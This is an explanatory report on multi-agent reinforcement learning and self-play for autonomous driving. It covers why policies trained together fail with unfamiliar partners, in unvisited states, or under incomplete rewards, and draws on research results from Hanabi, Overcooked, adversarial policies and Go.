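# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in unforeseen situations, and why it matters for autonomous vehicles

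## Multi-agent reinforcement learning, driving policies and unforeseen situations

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-makers at once, by trial and error, in a shared environment. In driving research, these are usually simulated cars. Each car tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. Its score depends partly on the other cars, which are also learning, so the problem changes as the car learns. Training produces a driving policy, a rule that determines what the car does next based on what it observes. This rule is usually stored in a neural network. Engineers train policies in simulators because training takes far more driving, and causes far more crashes, than anyone could allow on public roads. A policy can therefore perform very well in simulated traffic and then encounter something on a real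 road that the simulator never included.

Driverless cars have had trouble when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a situation learner drivers handle without special practice. The Police Executive Research Forum's (PERF) *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025) collects the experience of police officials in four American cities where robotaxis carry passengers. Nicole Jones, a deputy chief in San Francisco, described a Waymo robotaxi that stopped for a motorcycle officer at an intersection and then drove around the officer into a motorcade's lane. The officials also said they had not found that driverless cars endanger the public more than human drivers do.

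Even if no officer had ever appeared in its training, a policy would take some action at that junction, because it returns an action for every input. That action depends on what the input contains and on what the training rewarded.

### Observations, actions and rewards

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, which here is the software driving one car. Many times a second, it receives an observation, selects an action and collects a reward, which is a single number. Training aims to maximize the return, which Donatus, Ter and colleagues (2025) define in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* as the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The policy, written π(a | o), gives the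 probability of each action a when the observation is o.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a short specification. Each simulated car receives its own speed and destination, the vehicles within a limited range, and the nearby lanes and road edges. Its action is a small change in position and heading. Its reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. In other designs, the car controls its acceleration and steering instead. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), for example, a car picks one of 91 actions, each combining one of 7 acceleration levels with one of 13 steering settings.

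With the officer back at the junction, a car with only the inputs that Wang and colleagues list would respond as it would on any other day, because those inputs don't include a raised arm. The reward doesn't cover red lights either, or the people entitled to overrule them. A system with richer inputs would detect the officer, but quite possibly as a pedestrian, and a policy that has learned to handle pedestrians might then wait for the officer or steer around them instead of following the signal. Both policies would still choose an action, because the probabilities π(a | o) add up to 1 over the available actions for any observation. A choice that looks confident may therefore rest on no relevant experience.

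### The game that the cars play

When several cars learn together, researchers need a formal description that covers all of them. Wang and colleagues use the partially observable stochastic game. It is a "game" because each agent's result depends on what the others do, "stochastic" because chance may influence what happens next, and "partially observable" because no agent sees everything. The paper on uncertainty-driven self-play uses the name "partially observable Markov game" for much the same structure. The definition has ten parts, illustrated here with two cars approaching each other on a street where parked vans leave room for only one to pass.

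| Symbol | Meaning | The two cars |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of agents | 2 |
| S | possible states of the whole scene | positions, speeds and destinations of both cars, and the vans |
| Aⁱ | actions open to agent i | accelerate, hold speed, brake, steer |
| Oⁱ | observations agent i can receive | its own speed and destination; the other car, when in range |
| P | probabilities of the next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | how both cars move, and whether they touch |
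| Zⁱ | rule fixing what agent i observes | leaves out the other car's destination |
| rⁱ | reward to agent i | 1 for arriving, −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road |
| H | number of steps before the episode ends | 90, or nine seconds at ten steps a second |
| γ | discount factor | 0.99 |
| b₀ | probabilities of the starting states | where the cars begin, and how fast |

Suppose one car goes through the gap first and arrives after 40 steps, while the other waits and arrives after 80. With γ at 0.99, the first car earns a discounted reward of about 0.67 and the second about 0.45. If both wait until time runs out, both earn nothing. If both go and collide after 20 steps, each gets about −0.61.

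The narrow street has two good solutions, one for each order of passing. Each is a Nash equilibrium, because a car that changed its choice alone would do worse. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, note that most such games have more than one equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium value whatever the opponent does. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) observes that most of the famous successes of self-play came in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving is probably not one of them. There is no such guarantee on the narrow street, where a car following one solution may meet a car following the other, and then both enter the gap.

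### Self-play and the shared policy

Self-play means that an agent trains against copies of itself. In driving, researchers usually let one network control every car in the scene. The network takes each car's own observation and returns an action for that car, so the cars behave differently at any moment even though they share a policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* uses one policy for up to 64 vehicles, and the 91-action system uses one for 32. Wang and colleagues give two practical reasons for sharing. The network does not grow with the number of cars, and it learns from the experience of all of them at once.

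The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The cars drive for a while under the current policy. For each action they took, the algorithm estimates an advantage A: how much better the outcome was than the average to be expected from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Large adjustments based on a limited batch of driving can wreck a policy, so PPO limits what any one adjustment can gain. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises the average of

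min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, for example, a good action that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once it passes 0.12 in that round. In the "independent" form that Wang and colleagues use, each car treats all the others as part of its surroundings. Those surroundings change as the others learn, a difficulty known as non-stationarity, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) counts among the main challenges of the method. Nothing in the procedure corrects the network's output for observations that never arise in the simulator.

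Copies of one policy still have to settle who goes first on the narrow street, and they can use any visible difference to do so. For example, the car with the vans on its side might wait, or the car nearer the gap might go. Researchers call such a rule a convention, and either one works as long as both cars follow it, which they always do in training. *CoPark* (2026), a study of cars manoeuvring in a shared car park, notes that the learned policy controls every partner in training, but that partners in use need not share it. Human drivers don't share it. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that earns a high reward among its copies may be unpredictable to people.

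*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road for Gigaflow, the best-known self-play driving system. The figure comes from a self-play evaluation, in which the other cars ran the same policy as the car being tested. It is therefore strong evidence that the policy can drive among copies of itself, but much weaker evidence that it can drive among unfamiliar drivers, for which there are other tests.

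Reinforcement learning in a driving simulator need not be multi-agent. In the single-agent version, one car learns while the rest of the traffic repeats recorded human trajectories (log replay) or follows a fixed formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. *DriveZero* (2026) compares the two approaches directly. One policy learned alone in a mixture of replayed and formula-driven traffic, while another, trained through self-play, also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Averaged over six evaluations, the two performed about equally, and self-play brought no consistent advantage. The comparison covers only one system and one set of benchmarks, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer who mentions reinforcement learning means self-play, or that self-play must produce the better driver.

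### New situations, new partners and broken sensors

The expected return of a policy π is J(π, π′; m) when the other road users follow π′ in an environment m. Self-play maximises J(π, π; m), averaged over the environments in the simulator. On the road, the car's expected return is J(π, π′; m′). "Unforeseen" therefore covers a change in the other road users' policy, from π to π′, and a change in the environment, from m to m′. Either change can lower the return.

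A situation shift replaces m, so the place, weather, objects, events or rules differ from those in training. Ice alters P because it changes how the car moves, and fog alters Z because it changes what the car can observe. The officer changes what counts as driving well but not the physics. A partner shift replaces the second π with π′, as when other drivers yield later than the simulated ones did or edge forward to claim a gap. The two shifts often occur together. At the junction, drivers who follow the officer's signal run a red light, and the car may never have encountered traffic that behaves that way.

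Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether policies can handle a new partner or a new environment but not the other. They used a grid world where two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. All the methods they compared did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. When the goals moved, agents trained by ordinary self-play failed, as did agents trained with varied partners in one fixed layout. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with a new partner. When both changed, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied layouts and partners together.

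The earlier paper *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) was more hopeful, finding that training on varied environments also improved cooperation with new partners. The results are compatible, since a method can help with new partners and still leave a gap. But the newer experiment shows that success with one kind of change, in environment or in partner, does not establish success with the other. A grid with two goals is very different from traffic, so the size of the drop there does not indicate how large it would be on a road.

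Wang and colleagues offer a better guide to how much a change of situation can affect a driving policy. They took a policy that had learned to imitate human drivers in Boston and ran it, unchanged, in a simulation of Singapore, where the road layouts differ and traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination in 42% of the trials. After self-play in a simulator built from Singapore's map, the rate rose above 90%. The 42% result is not evidence against multi-agent training in particular, because that policy was trained by imitation and self-play improved it. However, the engineers knew about this change beforehand and could get a map, which they could not do for an unforeseen event such as a motorcade.

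Equipment faults differ from unfamiliar situations. A mud-covered camera or a dead lidar (the laser scanner that measures distances) deprives the car of information it would normally have, and the remedy is usually a hardware check and a spare sensor. In an unfamiliar situation, every component may be working. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes beside it look clear, but the right response may still be to take another route or turn round. The sensors have measured the free space correctly, but those measurements don't capture the significance of the fire. UN guidance on automated driving, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, similarly treats performance in nominal, critical and failure situations separately.

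### Operating conditions and levels of automation

No developer currently offers a driverless car for every road in all weather. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of the UN's global rules requires the manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic to be expected. UN News (2026) reported that the rules were adopted in June 2026 and require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

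The domain keeps the car away from many surprises. A robotaxi that does not operate in snow, for example, needs no policy for snow. But the domain is defined in broad categories, so a car can be well inside it and still meet a situation its policy cannot handle. "City streets in daylight, dry weather, speeds up to 35 miles an hour" includes both the junction with the officer and the burning vehicle. The manufacturer's documents specify the limits of the domain, but not the limits of the policy's experience.

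The level of automation determines who must act when the system cannot cope. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out levels 0 to 5 in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines them by the roles of the person and the system, both in ordinary driving and in the fallback when something goes wrong. A level applies to the feature in use, and one car may have features at different levels.

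At level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person remains the driver. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take control at any time, with or without a warning. If the car heads for the officer, the driver has to stop it. A driver who is reading a phone still has that duty. SAE International stresses that the design of the system determines the roles, however people actually behave.

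At level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is engaged, and the person may stop watching but must remain available. The system can request that the person take over, for example when the required conditions no longer hold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* adds that the request may never come after a mechanical failure, and the driver must still take over. The example of the officer shows a weakness in this scheme. A takeover request depends on something in the car detecting that the system cannot handle the situation, and a policy that always returns an action does not provide that signal by itself.

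*Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, with the people on board as passengers. The system therefore has to provide its own fallback, which normally means bringing the vehicle to a stable stop (the minimal risk condition). A remote employee may advise it. Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4, so how a policy handles unfamiliar situations matters most for them, because nobody in the car is responsible for noticing those situations.

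### What developers have said about their training

The research systems above are mostly simulations, though some academic groups aim to drive on real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes work towards a deployment in Tartu, Estonia, with models that do not yet match Gigaflow's performance. The main public evidence about commercial vehicles is what the companies have chosen to publish about themselves, and the next few paragraphs rely entirely on it.

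PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, makes the most explicit claim, suggesting that self-play training could make its SuperDrive system "near-impossible to surprise". Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, describes simulated drivers that pursue their own objectives and learn by interacting. The company uses the resulting traffic to train SuperDrive, and its engineers deliberately make that traffic more difficult, for instance by ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. SuperDrive combines this training with more than 7 million miles of human driving data, and a separate layer, Guardrails, checks the planned paths for collisions before the lorry commits to one. Being hard to surprise is at least a reasonable ambition for lane changes, merges and cut-ins, where new situations are combinations of familiar elements. But practising simultaneous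 lane changes, however many, does not teach the system how to respond to a police officer.

In *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes a "self-play-based framework" for its driving policy. The framework places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads and, according to the company, generates billions of hours of driving overnight. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Shashua, the chief executive, told investors on an earnings call that the framework is based on multi-agent reinforcement learning and is "fully productized". His statement does not establish how much of any particular vehicle's behaviour comes from this training.

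Waymo says less about multi-agent methods, although it has far more driverless experience. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, says the company uses reinforcement learning in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Traffic can react without learning, and neither this account nor the one from 2025 mentions self-play. Waymo also describes an independent layer in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

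Waymo and Mobileye handle the officer in similar ways, and neither relies on more practice in simulated traffic alone. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to interpret hand signals and other scenes that it describes as "far outside" the Driver's standard training data. The model is too slow to control the car, so it supplies hints to the faster system. Mobileye likewise uses a slower layer to deal with an officer who blocks a lane. This layer can change the car's priorities but does not steer. Waymo had shown a car obeying an officer's gestures at a junction with dead traffic lights years earlier, in a video that Futurism's *Passing Through* described. The San Francisco complaints came after that successful demonstration, so the problem evidently had not been solved.

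A robotaxi incident, such as the car driving around the motorcycle officer, is evidence about which surprises occur on real streets and how well the fallback handles them. It does not by itself show that multi-agent training fails in unforeseen situations. The public does not know whether Waymo trains by self-play, and the error could have arisen in perceiving the officer, interpreting the signal, choosing the path or in the layer that approved it.

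## Why policies trained together fail outside their training

Nobody outside a robotaxi company can trace a mistake on the road back to the training that produced it. Researchers can come much closer in a simulator, because they know the reward, can inspect every training run and can pair any two policies. They have found several separate causes of failure in these experiments. More training, or more varied training, removes only some of them.

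### Scenes that training never reaches

Self-play maximises J(π, π; m), the expected return of a policy among its own copies. That expectation is a sum over trajectories, where a trajectory τ is one complete sequence of scenes and actions:

J(π, π; m) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ)

R(τ) is the discounted reward collected along the way, and p(τ) is the probability that the trajectory happens at all. With two cars, p(τ) is the probability b₀(s₀) of the starting scene, multiplied at every step t by

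π(a¹ₜ | o¹ₜ) · π(a²ₜ | o²ₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ).

The policy π appears inside p(τ), once for each car, so it determines which trajectories count as well as how the cars fare in them. If the two cars never produce a scene in which a vehicle stands sideways across the lane, every trajectory with that scene has probability zero and adds nothing to the sum. Changing the policy's response in that scene from hard braking to full throttle would therefore leave J unchanged.

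A small change in the action probabilities for one observation changes the training score J in proportion to how often the cars meet that observation. Rare scenes therefore have little influence on what the policy learns, and scenes that never occur in training have none. The network still returns an action for those absent scenes, using weights that training adjusted for other scenes. The action may well be sensible, since networks often generalise, but the training score doesn't measure whether it is. Early in training, cars that still drive badly do end up sideways across lanes. But PPO learns only from recent driving, so once the cars stop getting into that position, training no longer maintains what they learned about recovering from it.

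*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a guessing game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. The press lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even reveals the animal, whichever button Alice chose. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal. Players from ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners but failed with others, because each Bob had overfitted to the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. The game did not require the players to agree on a convention, so the failures came entirely from states they had not visited in training.

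### How small risks add up over a ride

A policy may rarely leave familiar ground at any given moment, but it makes a great many decisions. Assume a chance of 1 in 10,000 per decision that the car enters a scene unlike its training. At ten decisions a second, a 20-minute ride contains 12,000 decisions, and the probability of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

| Chance per decision | In a nine-second test | In a 20-minute ride |
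|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 70% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 1.2% |

Simulated driving tests often last nine seconds, as they did in Wang and colleagues' Singapore simulation. A policy that entered situations unlike its training in fewer than one such test in a hundred would look excellent, but it would still enter them on most 20-minute rides.

The calculation assumes that every decision carries the same independent risk, which isn't true on real roads. A construction site produces hundreds of unfamiliar observations in a row, so departures cluster, and fewer rides contain one than the calculation implies. A departure also need not lead to a crash if the policy can recover, and self-play has an advantage over imitation here. A policy that only copies recorded drivers has seldom seen the results of its own small errors, which can compound, whereas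 a self-play policy has practiced recovering from its own errors throughout training. But it has had no such practice with the errors, or even the ordinary habits, of other drivers.

### Two good solutions that do not fit together

Two cars meet on a narrow road, one northbound and one southbound, and each must choose at the same moment whether to go or yield. Each car's reward is 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both yield, and -10 if both go and collide. One training run settles on "northbound goes", and another, with the same code but a different random seed, settles on "southbound goes".

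| Northbound car from | Southbound car from | Result | Reward to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| run A | run A | northbound goes, southbound yields | 1 |
| run B | run B | southbound goes, northbound yields | 1 |
| run A | run B | both go | −10 |
| run B | run A | both yield | 0 |

Policies from the same run score 1 together, and the mixed pairs average −5. Researchers call the mixed test cross-play, and they use the drop from the self-play score to measure how much a policy depends on the partners it trained with. Both policies have met this road and an oncoming car many thousands of times, so unvisited states don't explain the drop. Further training within either run wouldn't change anything, because its policies already earn the maximum score.

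The two runs have learned different conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in describing a convention as self-sustaining. "Northbound goes" sustains itself because if one southbound car stopped yielding, it would crash.

### Learning against a moving target

Which convention a run ends up with is largely a matter of chance, and the reason is that the cars learn at the same time. For the northbound car, the probability that its action aᴺ leads to the next scene s′ is

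Σ π(aˢ | oˢ) · P(s′ | s, aᴺ, aˢ),

summed over the southbound car's possible actions aˢ. The physics, P, stays fixed, but the policy π changes with every update.

Suppose the southbound car on the narrow road goes with probability q. The northbound car then earns 1 − 11q on average by going and q by yielding. The two are equal when q is 1/12. At the start of training both cars choose at random, so q is 1/2, going earns −4.5 and yielding earns 0.5. Both cars therefore learn to yield. As they yield more often, q falls below 1/12 and going becomes the better choice, although the cars' estimates from earlier driving may still favour yielding. Then one car happens to go a little more often, which makes yielding better for the other. As the other car yields more, going becomes safer for the first, and the run settles into one of the two conventions, though a different random seed could have led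 to the other.

This non-stationarity can make training slow or unstable, since each car keeps adjusting to partners that have already changed. If training goes well, the cars' policies eventually stop changing, and each car stops encountering varied behavior. The northbound car then meets only partners that yield promptly, and gets no further experience of drivers who hesitate or push through.

Deliberately varying the training conditions can make the difficulty worse. Zhang and colleagues trained grid-world agents that coped with new goals and new partners together, and they note that varying both at once makes training especially non-stationary. They dealt with this partly by freezing the partners before the final agent began to learn, which kept its learning targets fixed, and partly by training the agent to predict the next state of the game. Cross-play scores fell clearly when they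 removed the prediction task.

### Hanabi and the search for partners who had never met

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning method separate designers should agree on if their agents must cooperate without having practised together. Their example was self-driving cars from several firms. They introduced this problem, called zero-shot coordination, with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play always settles on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers can single out only the 0.9 lever, and if both choose it, they score 0.9 every time.

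Other-Play finds that lever by changing the training objective. During training, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling, chosen from those that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Policies can no longer learn to coordinate on "the third lever", because each player's third lever may be a different one.

Hu and colleagues then tried the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and must use a limited supply of hints to lay the cards down in order. The maximum score is 25. The researchers trained twelve networks with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. Ordinary self-play networks averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another, which is called cross-play. In one cross-play pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but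 its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffles the colours separately for each player, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a side task, predicting whether a card was playable, raised it to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board-game club also played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed from it only in the random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

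The narrow road shows a drawback of Other-Play. If the road is perfectly symmetrical, a policy that cannot use direction can only choose at random. Its best option is to go, rather than wait, with probability 1/12, which earns about 0.08 per meeting, whether it meets a stranger or a copy of itself. Both cars wait in 84% of meetings. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that once training has removed the arbitrary conventions, the agents may have no signal left to coordinate on. In its proposed solution, each agent can see where the other is directing its attention, and the two settle on a shared choice during play.

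Parked vans on one side of the road would provide a signal, but "the car beside the vans waits" and "the car beside the vans goes" work equally well. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can fail in this way because its objective can have several incompatible best solutions. Human drivers usually have a law or a local habit that breaks the tie, but neither can be derived from the geometry of the road.

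### Overcooked, and two explanations for one failure

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait, plate the soup and serve it, and every soup earns both of them 20 points. In five kitchens, the researchers compared agents trained by self-play, in a population of other agents, or with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, using some to build that model and the rest to build a second simulated human for testing.

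Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt to an inflexible partner and the simulated human could not. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup while the person filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it relied on traffic flowing in one direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

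Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the human model might have helped only because its erratic play pushed the agent into a wider range of states, and that its resemblance to a human hardly mattered. They thought this unlikely. Gessler and colleagues later found that this explanation was largely right in these kitchens. They recorded states from games between separately trained agents, then trained each agent by ordinary self-play starting from those states, so no agent trained with an unfamiliar partner.

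| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself / cross-play | With wider starting states: with itself / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Much of what had looked like poor coordination was an inability to handle states the policies hadn't visited in training. The Cramped Room result also helps explain when to expect trouble. That kitchen offers few good ways to work, so separate training runs learn much the same one. By the same reasoning, an open road with a clear right of way should cause less trouble than a gap where either car could go first.

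The fix relied on extra starting states from games between the same agents that later met in the test. A developer can't collect such states from drivers nobody has encountered.

Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which only one cook sees the recipe, so the cooks must communicate and wider coverage of starting states is not enough. In one of these kitchens, agents trained from a wider range of starting states scored 161 in self-play and −55 in cross-play. They had learned private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on a counter, and could not interpret the signals of unfamiliar partners.

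### Rewards that leave something out

A policy can also fail while maximising its reward. Suppose we use the weights from the street with the parked vans, 1 for arriving and −0.75 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.99. A car can go now and arrive after 40 steps, with a probability p of colliding at step 20 instead, or it can wait two seconds and arrive safely after 60 steps. Going is worth 0.67(1 − p) − 0.61p and waiting is worth 0.55, so going has the higher expected return whenever the collision risk is below about 9%. Few passengers would accept such a risk to save two seconds. Wang and colleagues, who used these weights, also kept their policy close to one that imitated human drivers.

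Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. This would not reduce its reward if the other cars were copies that drove the same way. Developers can add terms to the reward, and Gigaflow's used nine, but each term may have side effects.

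*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) describes a series of reward designs tried on a small simulated highway. Rewarding any forward speed made the car too cautious. A large reward for high speed made it accelerate constantly and crash early. With a smaller reward for high speed, it avoided crashing but kept switching between empty lanes until the researchers also rewarded it for staying on the right.

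They caught those faults because the faults were visible in the simulator. An omission that makes no difference in simulation is harder to find. For example, if no simulated officer ever directs traffic, a reward that ignores officers produces the same scores as one that accounts for them.

Training can also leave out something the other person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and sets out to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied population of partners added onions anyway, producing mixed soups that matched no order. Its training partners had all pursued the same reward, though in different ways.

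### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Everything so far concerns games in which both sides can gain. Two lines of experiments have shown that strong self-play agents can lose to very poor players even in two-player zero-sum games, where they should be safest because an opponent's mistakes can only help them.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned contests such as running past a blocker. The runners had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze a runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker never stood up, but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its footing. This blocker won 86% of the contests, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's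 position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, which shows that the blocker had been winning almost entirely because of what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way.

Novelty alone doesn't explain the result. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were just as unlike anything in training, but they won less than 1% of the time. (In a penalty-kick game, though, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.) Only a small share of unfamiliar behaviours beat the runner, and finding one took a search. Retraining the runner against the winning blocker protected it only from that blocker, and a new search found another that beat it.

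The same attack can also defeat a much more capable policy than those robots had. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) repeated it on KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human player. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a threat that a human novice can learn to spot.

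*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to repair the fault. The first was to train KataGo on positions from the attack, as its developer had already done. KataGo then never lost to the original adversary, but after further training that adversary won 92% of games. The second was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary still beat the resulting program in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the compute spent training the program. The third was a different type of neural network, which had the same weakness. This ruled out the network design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely one, since an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

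These results don't transfer directly to traffic. Most drivers are not trying to make a robotaxi crash, and the attackers could query a frozen copy of their victim millions of times. Gleave and colleagues also chose zero-sum games because in a partly cooperative activity like driving, even an ideal policy may be exploitable. But the experiments do show that a policy can be skilled on average and still have serious gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues found a milder version of this on their highway, where cars trained to cause collisions lowered the reward of a policy that had learned in rule-based traffic. A policy retrained among those cars did better, but it was not tested against newly trained attackers, which had defeated the Go defences.

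### Coordination with strangers since 2025

Until recently, no method did well in the new Overcooked kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues largely closed the gap by giving a language model two hours to write a policy as an ordinary computer program. The model could test its program only against a copy of that program, but they instructed it to write one that would cooperate well with programs others had written independently. In the kitchen where policies trained by ordinary self-play score 145 with themselves and −81 in cross-play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. Some of the programs detected when a partner departed from an established convention, and then set up a new one.

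The instruction mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead asked for the highest self-play score, the usual objective, the more capable models produced higher scores and larger gaps. Their greater skill led to more specialised conventions.

The Hanabi results from Chirra and colleagues show that cross-play can overestimate how well agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by self-play with a bonus for keeping the policy random scored 24.43 out of 25 across separate runs, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with that bot, and 20.25 after the model had read a description of the conventions. This improvement is encouraging because traffic law is also a written set of conventions, although much of what drivers do at a narrow gap is not written down. Chirra and colleagues caution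 that their results are not evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world, and note that models may cooperate partly because their earlier training gave them similar knowledge.

Cross-play remains useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether agents trained by the same method can work together despite small differences in their code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used 22 variants of the code to train Other-Play agents for a cooperative card game called Yokai. They discarded eleven variants whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 together and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so the programming differences made little difference among competent agents. The study covered only one game, and every agent had learned by Other-Play.

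Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play two Overcooked kitchens with agents trained by six methods. The participants scored highest with the agent trained across varied kitchens and partners, and rated it the most adaptable. But agents trained by self-play across many kitchens still acted differently in the same situation. When holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to put it in and others to walk left.

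### How far scale and variety help

Cornelisse and colleagues gave a driving policy about 63 years of simulated experience in 15 hours of computation. Their pure self-play policy collided in 1.0% of scenarios when it controlled every car. When the other road users repeated recorded human trajectories, it collided in 2.7% and was at fault in 2.1%. Some of the increase occurred because replayed drivers don't brake for anyone. Still, even this much training left a gap, which a little human driving data narrowed. The gap is also far smaller than the collapse in Hanabi, which is what we would expect if most traffic scenes have only one sensible solution.

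Training on more, and more varied, scenes works best against unvisited states. Each new map, starting position or type of driver adds scenes to the sum that training maximises, provided the simulator can produce them. The accumulated risk also falls, but only a very large improvement makes it negligible. At 1 departure in 10 million decisions, a fleet giving 100,000 twenty-minute rides a day would still have departures in about 120 of them.

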